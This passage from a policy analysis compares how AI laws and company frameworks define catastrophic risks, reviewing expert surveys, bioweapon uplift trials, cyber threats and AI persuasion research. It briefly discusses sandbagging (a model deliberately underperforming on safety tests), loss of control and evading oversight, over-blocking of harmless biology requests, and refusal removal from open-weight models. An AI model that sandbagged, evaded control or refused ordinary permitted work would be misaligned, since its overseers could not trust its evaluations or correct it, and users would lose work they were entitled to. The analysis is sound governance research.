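All three tests consider how hard a harm is to reverse, but the European one gives this less weight. A slow harm that people could still remedy fails OpenAI's test, and Anthropic seems to require irreversibility. The EU treats difficulty of reversal as one consideration among several, which helps explain why its list includes manipulation, since people can sometimes correct a false belief.

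Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) includes a step to identify additional risks specific to a model's capabilities. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes "structured processes" for finding systemic risks, and it identifies only the four in the Code.

Stelling and colleagues give some reason to doubt that companies are looking very hard for other risks, though it may be that no others qualify. They scored the twelve policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and most companies got close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The policies concentrated on predefined categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The scores reflect written commitments, so a company might do more than its score suggests.

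### The lists compared

The table shows five lists, including one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Chin reports that the Forum places three kinds of threat within the "current domain of consensus".

| List | What it names | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and some serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; evading control | Cyberattacks directed by humans; manipulation; automated research |
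| Anthropic's proposal | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated research | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Manipulation; nuclear weapons and self-replicating models, except as research topics |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Automated research as a separate category |
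| Frontier Model Forum | CBRN threats; advanced cyber threats; advanced autonomous behaviour | Manipulation; automated research as a separate category |

None of the five includes mass unemployment, environmental damage or the concentration of power, although a company that signed the EU Code might identify them through its duty to look for other risks.

Some of the differences are smaller than they look. OpenAI's governance framework covers the EU's four risks and treats self-improvement as one route to loss of control. It takes its severity threshold from California's law, leaving out serious injuries, and applies it to "systemic risk", a European term with no numerical threshold. OpenAI therefore counts as few as 51 deaths as severe harm in this framework, but sets the threshold at thousands of deaths in another policy.

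### Why automated research is on the list

Anthropic lists automated research because it could "accelerate or amplify" the other three risks, though the research doesn't kill anyone by itself. A model that writes training code and runs experiments overnight does the same work as the developer's own staff, only faster. OpenAI worries that new capabilities could appear so quickly that its oversight would no longer be enough to identify and contain their dangers.

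Speed matters because models could advance several generations between risk reports. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement includes a model that delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to publish a risk report every six months. Roughly one new generation would appear between reports at the 2024 pace, compared with six at the faster pace. A dangerous ability that emerged in the second of those six could be four generations old before a report described it. Anthropic accepts that reports may have to become more frequent if progress accelerates.

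It is less clear why OpenAI tracks self-improvement but not other capabilities that cause harm only indirectly. One of its Research Categories is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests. OpenAI explains that some capabilities are in this group because they "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine its safeguards, and sandbagging seems to be one of them. Self-improvement doesn't cause direct harm either. OpenAI says it tracks self-improvement because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration is plausible, new and potentially irremediable, and because it has separate evaluations for this ability. A model that could hide its abilities from every test would also be new and hard to remedy, so the availability of evaluations may explain the difference.

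Automated research makes more sense as a category for testing than for reporting deaths or blocking models. A developer can test whether a model does the work of a research engineer, so requiring that test is reasonable. It would be strange to require reports of deaths from automated research, because the deaths would come from a virus or a cyberattack, which the list already covers. Blocking a model merely because it speeds up research would also be hard to justify, since the same ability could speed up work on vaccines or AI safety. The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October 2026 does not include automated research among its grounds for blocking a model.

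### What experts rank highest

Neither company's framework systematically compares these dangers with the ones it leaves out. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) attempted such a comparison in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

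The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. For each risk in their own areas of expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They made these estimates for two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations took no additional precautions against AI risks and one in which they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

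In the scenario without new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These five had the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
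| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

Precautions lowered the estimates for every risk, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Three of those five do not appear on any list in the earlier table.

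These percentages are hard to take at face value, partly because of how the study defines catastrophe. It treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. California's thresholds imply $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, which is 200 times as much. Financial losses therefore reach the study's threshold far more easily than deaths do. Saeri and colleagues initially set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The experts also rated harm over five years, and it didn't have to come from a single incident. The percentages therefore don't show whether an expert who put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 13% was thinking of one large incident or many small frauds adding up.

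The experts may also be too pessimistic. They specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some volunteered through a public form, and these volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse catastrophe, which one tournament defined as at least about 800 million deaths. The definitions differ so much that they could explain much of the gap between the estimates.

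Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the estimates as if the risks were independent, because they didn't ask about the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Under that assumption, if 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 85%.

The ranking is also uncertain. The top five averages differ by only 0.05 points, and between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the comparison is partly between different groups of people. The study avoided this second problem by also asking all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The study is weak evidence of how likely any of these catastrophes is, but better evidence that many specialists don't consider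 weapons and cyberattacks a far greater concern than the other risks.

### Are the lists too short?

Defenders of short lists can argue that attention is limited. Every extra category needs a threat model, a set of tests and people qualified to check the results, and Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high severity threshold, which it says is meant to give the worst risks the attention they deserve.

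A short list also helps with testing and agreement. A developer can measure before release whether a model helps novices grow a virus, but it has no comparable test for whether the model will erode trust in the courts over ten years. Governments and companies that disagree about free speech or wages can still agree on preventing a pandemic.

A longer list could also give the state too much power. Under one option in Anthropic's proposal, an agency could seek to restrict a model if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe in a listed category, so each added category would give officials another reason to intervene. A government that could withdraw a chatbot for spreading "false information" might well use that power against its critics.

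Critics reply that the lists leave out some harms for reasons that have little to do with how important they are. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human), Andrew Maynard compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that a risk usually has to pass before a company includes it in its framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls the risks that fail "orphan risks", and says they get less attention than their importance to society might justify.

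Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. His main example is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and which returned in 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the governance framework. He sees little evidence that the danger suddenly grew in between, and attributes the change to regulators' influence.

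The example supports him, but the two documents differ in other ways too. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as applying parts of that framework to legal obligations. Only the Preparedness Framework gives self-improvement its own category, so the law doesn't always produce the more demanding list.

Other critics object to the focus on future catastrophes itself. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued in a 2023 statement that hypothetical dangers were distracting people from harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. A company could pass every test for biological weapons risk while its products discriminated against job applicants.

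OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons fits Maynard's measurability filter better than it fits the suspicion that lists reflect the priorities of security agencies. OpenAI does seek feedback from the US government when it decides which capabilities to track, and biological weapons and cyberattacks are familiar concerns for defence officials. But nuclear weapons are also a familiar concern for them, and OpenAI doesn't fully track those.

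Defenders can answer that a harm missing from a catastrophe list may still be covered by other rules. For example, discrimination law applies to employers who use AI to hire people, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will deal with persuasion through other policies and investigations of misuse. Maynard objects that OpenAI's measures are discretionary, with no published thresholds and no commitment to a particular response, so outsiders can't easily tell if the company weakens them.

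Companies already list risks they can't measure well, which weakens the argument from testability. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement, and uses the same word for its approach to manipulation. If immature tests are acceptable for loss of control, they can't be a sufficient reason to leave out manipulation. But naming manipulation has not achieved much so far. OpenAI gives it no graded tiers and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

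Experts in the Delphi study rank power centralisation close to weapons, which supports the critics. But Saeri and colleagues also argue that technical safeguards on a model can't resolve structural problems of this kind, and that these problems belong to competition policy, labour protection and other areas of governance. Requiring developers to test for "inequality" would probably lead to vague risk reporting and have no effect on wages.

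The worry about state power is still a good reason to keep the grounds for blocking a model narrow, but it is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to publish information. For example, a rule could require a developer to disclose what it knows about influence operations on its service without giving any official the power to withdraw the model because of them.

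## Biological weapons and cyberattacks

California, the EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum all list biological weapons and cyberattacks among the harms to prevent, but they agree less on what those terms cover. A biological attack could come from a student who grows a known virus or from a state laboratory that designs a new one, and a model that helps the student may be useless to the laboratory. A definition therefore has to specify the attacker, the stage of the work, whether the weapon is already known, and what the attacker could have done without the model.

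### Compared with what?

The amount of uplift a model provides depends on the baseline it is compared with. California's act uses public information from sources other than foundation models as the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

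Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the internet alone, 20% could with last year's best freely downloadable model, and 22% could with a new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points over the internet alone, but only two over the model people can already download. A developer who always made the second comparison could release a long series of models, each adding two points, and never find much uplift, even as novices' success rate climbed past 50%.

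A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Once dangerous help is freely available everywhere, every new model will show large uplift over a 2021 baseline, even if withdrawing that model would protect nobody. This matters much more for a power to block models than for a duty to test them. A regulator still wants to know what a model can do, but an official deciding whether to block it should ask what blocking it would change.

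Uplift also depends on the attacker's skill. California's weapons clause requires "expert-level" help, but doesn't specify who receives it. A novice might gain a lot from an explanation of basic technique that a virologist doesn't need. The virologist might gain more from help with a neighbouring field, but a state can usually hire a specialist in that field. A test on undergraduates therefore shows little about what a model would add to a state programme.

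Models can also help with one stage of an attack and not the next. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. A good plan may bring a bomber much closer to carrying out an attack, but someone with a plan for a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and the skill to use them.

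### A small calculation

In its simplest form, the expected annual harm from one kind of attack is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the number of deaths if it does. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 2% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
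| AI doubles the chance of success | 0.1 | 4% | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Attempts also triple | 0.3 | 4% | 1,000,000 | 12,000 |
| Faster vaccines also cut deaths by three quarters | 0.3 | 4% | 250,000 | 3,000 |

The model has the same effect on the chance of success in the last three rows, but expected deaths vary by a factor of four. A laboratory test can help estimate the chance of success, though it can't show how many people will try or how quickly health agencies will respond.

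Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from "lone wolf" attackers, meaning individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The estimate excludes states, and agents such as anthrax that would need a separate analysis. Righetti found that if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus, and also helped them plan an attack, the number of people able to carry out the technical work would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death figures are averages across many years with no deaths and rare years in which millions might die.

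The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not specialists. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience are more likely to attempt an attack than other graduates. The assumed rate for the biologists is about three in ten million per year. That figure has to be a judgement because such attacks are so rare, and the result is very sensitive to such assumptions. The model would give fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year if only the other graduates' laboratory success rose to 10%, fewer than 33,000 if only their willingness rose to one in a million, and more than 100,000 if both rose.

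Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%, a factor of about 85. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 0.6%. That median deserves limited confidence because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft first, and some of their ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap.

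Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that such a model would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, the central figure in the calculation, would be severe under any definition, with or without AI. AI raises the probability of such an epidemic, and a severity threshold doesn't specify how much of an increase is too much.

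### The laboratory trial

The best public evidence on the chance of success comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

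The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial gave no evidence that AI helped novices finish all three. It may have helped with individual steps. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, one of the central tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for manual work that people learn by watching.

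Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI hindering people, making no difference, or more than doubling their success rate. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. Under the same statistical model, the estimate for completing all three central tasks is about 1.3, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task would overstate the effect.

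Righetti, who is also an author of the trial, set the warning level at an increase of 10 percentage points. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 points below the internet group's, but the trial can't quite rule out a 10-point increase. The interval for the main outcome extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate of 6.6%, or about 17%, which is slightly more than 10 points higher. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. With rates as low as those they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

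These results may not hold for later models. Participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The models often recommended the wrong materials, but better models might not, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems have since reduced such errors. Participants may also get better at asking for help, since 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Other difficulties, such as keeping a sample free of contamination, may be harder to solve through chat. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, so it doesn't show how many novices would have failed before starting lab work.

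Trials like this are slow compared with model releases. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that July and Opus 5.5 in September. Requiring a full trial before each release would mean either delaying models for most of a year or relying on results for older ones.

### What forecasters expected

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked a larger group of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting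 experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

This does not mean the risk is now 1.5%. o3 was one of the models available in the trial, and the novices who had it were no more likely to finish. The forecasters may have been thinking of more skilled attackers, or taken a high score as a sign that much more capable models would soon follow. Either way, the test result seems a poor measure of how much a model helps novices.

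The forecasts also seem inconsistent. The median expert gave a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, which is lower than the figure for passing the troubleshooting test, although making a virus is a far more alarming ability. In an older forecasting exercise reported in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), 14 biosecurity experts gave an annual risk of 0.18% up to 2030 for an engineered pathogen that kills over 1% of the world's population. That would be about 80 million people, 800 times the threshold in the later study, yet the probability is more than half as high. The two panels were different, and perhaps experts believe that an engineered epidemic that spreads at all will spread everywhere. People who give very small probabilities may also not adjust them much for the size of the harm. Superforecasters in the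 older exercise gave a risk of 0.04%.

The later study's comparison is more useful than its absolute numbers. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The developer controls only the first measure. The same model could therefore pose quite different risks depending on a law about DNA sales, whose effect a test of the model cannot measure.

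### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic specifies the attacker and the weapon in more detail than California does. Its first threshold, CB-1, concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe.

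CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The team would normally have to recruit an expert of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world, and a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace that expert through the whole process from design to release. A model that made the expert work twice as fast but couldn't replace them would not necessarily count.

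Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. An earlier version referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams," according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies. Anthropic called the change a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it under the heading of an "updated threshold". In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It added that this was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That help might well have been enough to cross the threshold under the earlier wording.

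A reasonable argument for the new version is that "replace a world-leading specialist" gives testers something definite to look for, whereas nearly any good research tool helps an expert team a little. But the timing of the change shows how much the wording can matter. If a statute had used the company's threshold to trigger a suspension, the change from helping a team to replacing its scarcest member could have decided whether the model stayed on the market.

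Anthropic reached the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2, for Opus 5 in July and again for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests, attributes the verdict partly to weaknesses the company had already seen in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for other recent models, so the verdict made less practical difference than it might have. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. Such tests may be unavoidable when assessing whether a model can replace a person, but they make the verdict slow to reproduce.

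The biological misuse that Anthropic has disclosed involved working scientists rather than novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company banned scientists in five cases during 2026 because their use of Claude could have supported weapons development. In one case, a scientist was preparing a grant application for research that could have made a virus spread more easily, and the company found signs that the work was for a military research body. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* adds that the scientists had hidden the purpose of their research. Anthropic could not say that any of them meant harm, because the same work can lead to a vaccine.

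A definition based on capability avoids having to prove intent, but it also restricts many people who mean no harm. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on the model by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The company kept the blocks on dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology, so a toxicology student may still find the model unhelpful.

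A finding about a model's capabilities also doesn't show whether its safeguards are on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, for 11 months, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors who exchanged 133 million messages with its models. A definition that counts a developer's "use" of its own model, as California's does, at least covers this kind of gap.

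### Cyberattacks

Testers can observe a model's offensive ability much more directly for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. They can't release a pathogen to see whether an epidemic follows, but they can have a model attack a simulated network and watch how far it gets, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does. The results still need interpretation, since a simulation may lack the staff who would notice an intruder in a real company. But because the model carries out the attack itself, testers don't have to guess whether a novice could follow its instructions.

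In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Unlike CB-2, the definition doesn't describe the attacker's training or budget. That is sensible, because the user's skill matters much less when the model needs only a goal. The level also doesn't measure the user's intent, which still matters a great deal.

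The word "novel" is also less useful for defining cyber harms than biological ones. A new virus is especially dangerous because people may have no immunity to it, but a cyberattack can do enormous damage with familiar techniques if it reaches enough machines. A model could use such techniques to attack a thousand companies in a night. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, although the model equalled or beat its predecessors on every cyber test the company reported.

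Harvard's Belfer Center published a study in October 2026 of how a major terrorist attack using AI might happen. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, described it in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* as a "pre-mortem", an attempt to work out in advance what will have gone wrong. Casper considers the evidence on cyberattacks much firmer than the evidence on biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research and no major incident to study. He calls the best models superhuman at persistent attacks and at finding vulnerabilities, and thinks a large attack on important infrastructure might not require models much more powerful than these.

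Casper expects the attacker to use either a poorly protected closed model, which people can use only through its developer, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Developers of closed models can combine protections such as training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations and banning suspicious users. Someone who downloads an open model can train its refusals away for a few thousand dollars at most, and Casper counts about 15,000 such modified models on one popular website. Open models trail closed ones by roughly six months, so he thought an open model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 might appear by around Christmas 2026.

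The study uses a threshold found in certain frontier AI laws, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but applies it to any terrorist incident that AI enables. This makes its definition broader than California's in one respect. If terrorists used a chatbot to improve a truck bomb that killed 60 people, the attack would meet the study's definition if the chatbot's help was essential. It would not meet California's, because a conventional bomb is not among the weapons that definition lists and humans directed the attack.

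In Homeland Security Newswire, a researcher reports interviewing 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group. They described using leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and work out new tactics. The researcher adds that none of the known cases has reached a catastrophic scale.

Adding conventional weapons to the law would nevertheless make it very hard to separate the harm AI causes from the harm that would have happened without it. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, and attackers carried out most of those attacks without AI. If experienced bomb-makers had also consulted a chatbot, investigators would struggle to determine how many of the deaths the chatbot had contributed to.

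### Why there has been no billion-dollar attack

The Harvard Gazette reports that AI agents breached hundreds of company and government systems in 2026, but nobody has publicly tied a $1 billion loss to an AI model. Casper still describes a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a future event.

Breaking into a system and causing a catastrophe are different aims. A criminal who wants a ransom, for example, needs a victim who can still pay. CSIS explains that terrorist groups tend to be conservative about weapons because a new one that fails wastes time and money and damages their reputation, while familiar ones are dependable. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* reports that American officials were preoccupied after 2001 with terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, but that terrorists then produced only crude ones that killed few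 people. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

That history supports scepticism about intent, but it comes from a period when these weapons were hard to make. If the difficulty deterred some people, attempts may increase as the work gets easier. Righetti assumes that the rate at which graduates try would double once AI could help them.

A short period without a major attack is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If billion-dollar attacks happened at random, once every two years on average, there would still be a 78% chance of none in any given six months. And for much of 2026, the most capable models were available only through developers who could monitor their users. The record will be stronger evidence once attackers have had unrestricted models of the same quality for a year or two.

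Defenders may reduce the harm from cyberattacks by using the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Some people would therefore judge a model by its net effect and conclude that one which prevents more attacks than it enables poses no catastrophic risk. A rule that ignored defensive uses could keep a useful tool from hospitals and power companies that need it.

But the benefits and harms may fall on different people. A large bank can repair its software within days, while a small water company may take a year, and the bank's improved security does not protect the water company's customers. A developer could also claim defensive benefits that nobody can measure and use them to argue that it has no risk to report.

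Defences that change the probability of harm belong in the risk assessment. If most vulnerable systems have already been patched, an attack that exploits the flaw is less likely to cause $1 billion in damage. General benefits, such as cheaper security testing for everyone, don't make a particular attack less dangerous, so regulators can weigh them separately when deciding what to do about the model. The FRONTIER Act would broadly take this approach by leaving benefits out of its definition and having outside assessors weigh them later.

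## Mass disinformation and other harms that build up gradually

Mass disinformation is false or misleading content that someone deliberately spreads to a large audience. Unlike an epidemic or a blackout, it usually has no specific date or casualty count. It is one of the dangers people mention most often when they discuss AI and democracy, and experts in the Delphi study rated false information among the five most severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice covers part of it, but California's SB 53 does not cover it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists misinformation, along with bias and privacy, among the more immediate concerns that the act does not address.

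### Why American statutes leave it out

A statute like California's is poorly suited to disinformation, most obviously because the act requires a single incident. An influence campaign may consist of 50,000 posts over eight months, none of which does much harm on its own.

Removing that requirement would not be enough. Suppose a prankster asks a model for a convincing report that a city's water is poisoned and posts it, and 60 people die in the rush to leave. This single incident causes more than 50 deaths, but it would still fall outside California's definition because the kinds of conduct listed in AGORA's copy of the act do not include writing a false report.

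The damage from disinformation is also hard to measure. If a false story persuades 200,000 people to stay at home on election day, nobody has died and no property has been lost. For their expert survey, Saeri and colleagues put "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They concede that these may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths. Uncertainty by a factor of 100 is tolerable in a survey but not in a statute that imposes duties above a fixed threshold.

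The harm from a false story depends on its readers, who decide whether to believe it, whether to pass it on and what to do about it. A chemical attack also depends on a human choice, since somebody has to decide to release the agent, but the victims don't decide whether it affects them. Readers' decisions also have other causes, such as what their friends think and which party they already support, so a lawyer for the developer could argue that the model contributed very little to any of those decisions.

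The last obstacle is free-speech law. The US Supreme Court held in 2012 that a false statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) because it probably violated the First Amendment. A duty to test models for manipulation would restrict speech much less than a ban, but courts might block it too. In September 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as disinformation.

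A legislature that wanted an AI safety law to survive in court therefore had a good reason to limit it to weapons and crimes, regardless of how dangerous disinformation is.

### Manipulation in Europe and in company policies

The EU regulates harmful manipulation, a narrower category than disinformation. The Code of Practice from the European Commission (2025) defines it as the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, which can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be a large part of the public or a few people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code gives particular weight to conversations with several exchanges and to cases in which people don't know about the influence or can't reasonably detect it.

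This definition does not mention deaths or financial losses, and it does not require a mass audience, so a model that deceived one finance minister could qualify. Whether a case qualifies depends mostly on what counts as "distortion". Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do, and researchers usually reserve "manipulation" for attempts that deliberately subvert honesty, transparency or a person's ability to decide for themselves. A health ministry whose chatbot accurately explains the benefits of vaccination to ten million people is persuading them without distorting anything. It is harder to classify a political party whose chatbot makes only true statements but leaves out every fact that favours the other side.

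The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the category but found it too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. It also complained that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation, but another appendix gives "democratic processes" and "concentration of power" as examples of risks that developers should draw on when they look for further systemic risks. The complaint is still partly justified, because a developer must assess manipulation every time but only has to consider whether its model poses a risk to democratic processes in some other way.

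Google DeepMind (2026) has a comparable category, an "exploratory" critical capability level (its term for a capability threshold). It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company ran the associated tests on Gemini 3 Pro, comparing the beliefs and behaviour of participants who talked to the model with those of participants who had no AI. Because the threshold concerns direct conversations, it doesn't obviously cover a model that mass-produces fake news articles for people to read on their own, which is what many people imagine when they hear "AI disinformation".

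The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would instead address the risk through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Of the framework's five criteria, the hardest for persuasion to meet is probably that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because people can change their minds again.

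There is a practical argument for OpenAI's choice. Testing before release can show that a model is persuasive, but persuasiveness is also useful to teachers and charities, and the harm depends on who uses the model and for what. A developer can learn this only by watching how people use it. But a ban on political campaigning works only if the company can detect campaigns, and it doesn't cover models that other companies release for anyone to download. OpenAI also made its decision before the best evidence on the models' persuasiveness was available.

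### What the persuasion experiments found

That evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a human or a leading AI model, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

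Some of the human persuaders were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third experiment used professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
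|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

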